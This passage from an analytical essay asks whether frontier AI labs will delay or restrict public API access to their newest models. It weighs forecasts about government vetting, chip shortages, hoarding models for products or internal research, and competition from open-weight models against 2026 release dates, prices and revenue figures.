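Competition also makes a long delay risky. Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra eight days apart, both at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Google initially charged only $2 and $10 for Gemini 4 Carbon (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). If one of these companies had held its model back until spring, its customers could have bought from the other two.

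Ball also argues that broad access makes models safer, because a lab needs a lot of real use to learn which harmless requests its filters block. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company used its small preview of the model partly for this purpose. But the preview had only about 20 customers, who can't reveal as many kinds of mistake as millions can.

Events have supported his economic argument better than his political forecast. He expected the government to refuse every general release until it had a safety standard, but it cleared GPT-5.6 Sol less than two weeks later. Quartz (2026) reports that the public rollout began that Thursday, July 9.

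A good test is whether the next few flagship models reach the general API within a month. If one took longer than 51 days, its developer would probably have a successor nearly ready, and the delay could no longer be called short.

### Access rationed by security and chip supply

Leicht predicted before Fable's release that unlimited API access would become the exception. A new model would go first to American national security agencies, then to trusted defenders (mostly American companies), and then to firms that pass strict identity checks. Everyone else would use it through a chatbot, a coding agent or a product from one of a few large start-ups. Unlimited access would come only once the next generation of models had entered the same process.

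He gives three causes that reinforce one another. Dangerous abilities and copying make labs more careful about which customers they accept, a shortage of chips makes each new customer expensive to serve, and the US government gains a say over who gets access.

The events of June fit the first half of his forecast. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved GPT-5.6 Sol's preview customers one by one. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, saying it had told the government which partners were taking part. But ordinary API customers got Sol after 13 days, long before GPT-6 arrived.

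Dangerous abilities haven't led to longer delays either. OpenAI judged that Sol fell short of the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its risk framework, but still restricted access to it at first. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, according to AISI's report on its Zero Energy test, and put the model on general sale at once with its standard safeguards. OpenAI may have had more confidence in those safeguards by November, or the government may have had fewer objections.

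The price of Mythos has fallen so far, contrary to Leicht's prediction that a successor would cost more. Anthropic charged $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview and charges $40 for Mythos 5.2. The cost of a whole task can fall too. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

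Chips can be scarce even when model prices are falling, because customers give cheaper models more work. In September OpenAI added a separate error message for when its servers are overloaded. But a shortage may hurt subscribers before it hurts API customers. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let many subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for one week, then charged them for usage. Google also limits how much subscribers can use Carbon in Search each day.

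Extra use by a flat-fee subscriber brings in no extra revenue, so a lab that is short of chips should prefer API customers, who pay by use. Leicht describes the opposite, an open chatbot and a closed API. His argument is stronger for customers with little money, since a lab can ration access through high prices without refusing anyone.

Political rationing is harder to rule out. Leicht thinks the American government might use access as leverage in trade talks, or give American companies the first chance to buy scarce tokens. The government's ban on foreigners using Fable showed that it was willing to treat foreign customers differently, though it imposed the ban for security reasons.

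Leicht suggests that allied countries offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. A company that broke the agreement could lose the electricity for an expensive data centre, which would give it a reason to resist pressure from Washington to cut off access. However, a US government order could still override the contract.

The evidence would most clearly support Leicht's forecast if two flagship models in a row reached the general API only after vetted customers had received their successors. A model with a new dangerous ability, such as giving much better help with biology, would be a harder test than the November releases. If that model also reached ordinary customers within weeks, even with strict filters, his forecast would look much weaker.

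### The best models kept for the labs' own products

Alex Kantrowitz argues in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* that labs might stop selling access to their newest models and sell only products built on them. A lab with a long lead should sell access because it can charge a high price. If several labs are tied, models become cheap, and most of the profit goes to companies with the best products or the most chips. Kantrowitz thinks labs with a narrow lead are most tempted to withhold their models, and he puts OpenAI and Anthropic in this group.

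For example, Anthropic could use its newest model in its own tool for reading contracts and sell the previous model through the API. The company that summarises contracts would then have to compete with Anthropic using a worse model. Anthropic already sells Claude Code and Claude Design, and OpenAI has built its coding agent into ChatGPT, so both have products that could benefit from getting new models first.

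Kantrowitz considers this unlikely and acknowledges that it would probably destroy the labs' API revenue. Anthropic would take a particularly large risk. Patience reports that two customers provided about a fifth of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, or more than $3 billion, and that its quarterly revenue growth had slowed from about 147% to 45% by the third quarter. Shareholders would want to know how a new product could replace the lost sales.

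Hoarding also works only if competitors do the same. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5.2 for itself, the contract company could have bought GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later for the same price. Kantrowitz says there may be five, six or seven labs at the frontier. That many competitors would make models less profitable to sell, as he argues, but they would also make it very hard for one lab to keep good models away from other businesses.

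OpenAI has been trying to attract more API customers. In September it began offering developers the software that runs its Codex agent, through a service called the Agents API. In October it offered some ChatGPT subscribers up to $500 a month in free API credit. A company about to close its API would have little reason to do either. But the Agents API could make developers more dependent on OpenAI, because OpenAI manages the agent's sessions as well as the model.

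Google's new workplace agent chooses between Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for each job, according to Patience. Google evidently thinks its product is better with a competitor's model available, even though it has its own frontier model. Other product companies probably have a stronger need to buy models from several labs.

Meta is the most likely of these companies to take Kantrowitz's route. It has popular apps of its own but no cloud business or corporate sales force, so if it kept Muse Wonder for those apps, it would give up much less API revenue than Anthropic would by doing the same with its models.

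OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected hoarding. Kantrowitz quotes him as saying of advanced AI, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." In August Altman warned that a handful of companies could control the technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026). OpenAI earns money from wide access, so this principle has required little sacrifice so far. Its release of GPT-5.6 Sol in July is better evidence, because OpenAI opened the model to everyone the day after the government cleared it, when it could have given its own products a head start.

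Kantrowitz's scenario would become much more likely if a flagship model ran in Claude Code or ChatGPT for several months before other companies could buy access to it. But GPT-6.2 Astra was released in ChatGPT, Codex and the API on the same day.

### The best models kept for internal research

Labs already have models stronger than the ones they sell, at least for some kinds of work. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each.

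On November 30, Anthropic published four papers presenting an internal Claude model's findings on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. One describes a new attack, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). In early September, Altman told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". This was just before GPT-6 Astra's release, so he may have been talking partly about Astra.

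None of this proves that the labs plan to keep their best models to themselves. Every lab has a stronger model than the one it sells while it tests and prepares the next release. GPT-6.2 Astra came out six weeks after the mathematics papers and could be related to the model that wrote them. An internal model may also be too slow or expensive to sell. If a model can find attacks on encryption, the lab has a good reason to let cryptographers study the results first.

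The worry is that internal use could become more valuable to labs than sales. If a model can do AI research, a lab can use it to build a better model, which helps to build the next one. Selling access lets competitors study and copy the model and takes chips away from the research. Ball says all the labs plan to devote much of their computing power to automated AI research.

A lab can sell a model while also using it for research, so it would have reason to stop selling it only if keeping the model secret, or moving the chips that serve customers to research, were worth more than the sales. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost seven dollars in revenue for each dollar it spent serving customers. Moving those chips to research would mean losing that revenue, which also helps fund the research.

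Suppose a model would earn $1 billion a month after serving costs for six months. If the lab kept it private and used the serving chips for research, it might finish the successor two months sooner. The lab would give up $6 billion in exchange for two extra months of the successor's earnings, so it would come out ahead only if the successor earned more than $3 billion a month. If each new model sped up work on the next, however, the two-month lead could keep growing. A lab that expected this, and whose investors allowed it, might accept very large losses.

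Outsiders would struggle to notice such a change, because the lab could keep selling good models that were further and further behind its best. Ball therefore wants auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses AI in its own research, and to spend less effort on individual public models. He suggests that the government license private auditors, who could pay technical experts more than a government agency can. According to Patience, Anthropic has begun to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access to its internal systems.

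Those evaluators could report how long employees had used each model before its release. If that period grew from GPT-4's 218 days to more than a year while the labs kept announcing discoveries by unreleased models, hoarding would be a reasonable explanation. Mathematicians could also test public models in spring 2027 on new problems as hard as the ones OpenAI's model solved in October. If the public models did as well, the internal model's lead would have lasted only about six months.

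### Good enough open-weight models

The best closed models would also matter less if most customers were satisfied with open ones. In June 2026, open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the tokens on the routing service OpenRouter that Tunguz could classify as open or closed.

Tokens are a poor measure of how much customers value a model, though. If open models cost an average of $1 per million tokens and closed models cost $10, closed models would still receive about 82% of the money with these shares of usage. Tunguz also finds that use of open models jumps after new releases, when developers test them on a large scale, and some of those developers may not keep using them.

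Customers seem less eager to pay for the very best model. The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* described such a change in October. Altman told CNBC in July that every business was thinking about its AI spending, according to Quartz, and he promoted GPT-5.6 Sol partly for needing fewer tokens.

The labs have also cut their prices quickly. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in that series, by 80% three weeks after its general release, and cut Sol's output price by a third in August. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price 20% below that of Fable 5.1. These cuts may reflect lower serving costs and competition among the closed labs as well as pressure from open models.

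Many customers may want a new model but not the most expensive one. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra and nearly matches it on part of a coding test, according to Rojas. A company that moves from Astra to Sol no longer pays for OpenAI's best model but still uses OpenAI's API.

SemiAnalysis estimates that about 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released since April, which is good evidence that customers still pay for recent closed models. The estimate doesn't show how many chose the top model, because Anthropic released cheaper ones in the same period. Some customers also pay extra for speed. OpenAI charges twice the standard price for a mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast.

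If open models did win, many customers would still use an API, but they would pay a host such as Fireworks instead of Anthropic or OpenAI. The closed labs might respond by cutting prices further. Or they might keep their best models for their own products, as in Kantrowitz's scenario, since a lab loses less by doing this if it earns little from selling tokens.

Google's price increase is an early test of demand. Gemini 4 Carbon was due to double in price on December 1, to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If developers keep using it as much as before, they probably consider it worth more than the cheaper alternatives. Anthropic's accounts will be a better test over the next year. If use of Anthropic's models keeps growing but the company's margin falls far below 85%, open models and other competitors will have made those models much easier to replace.
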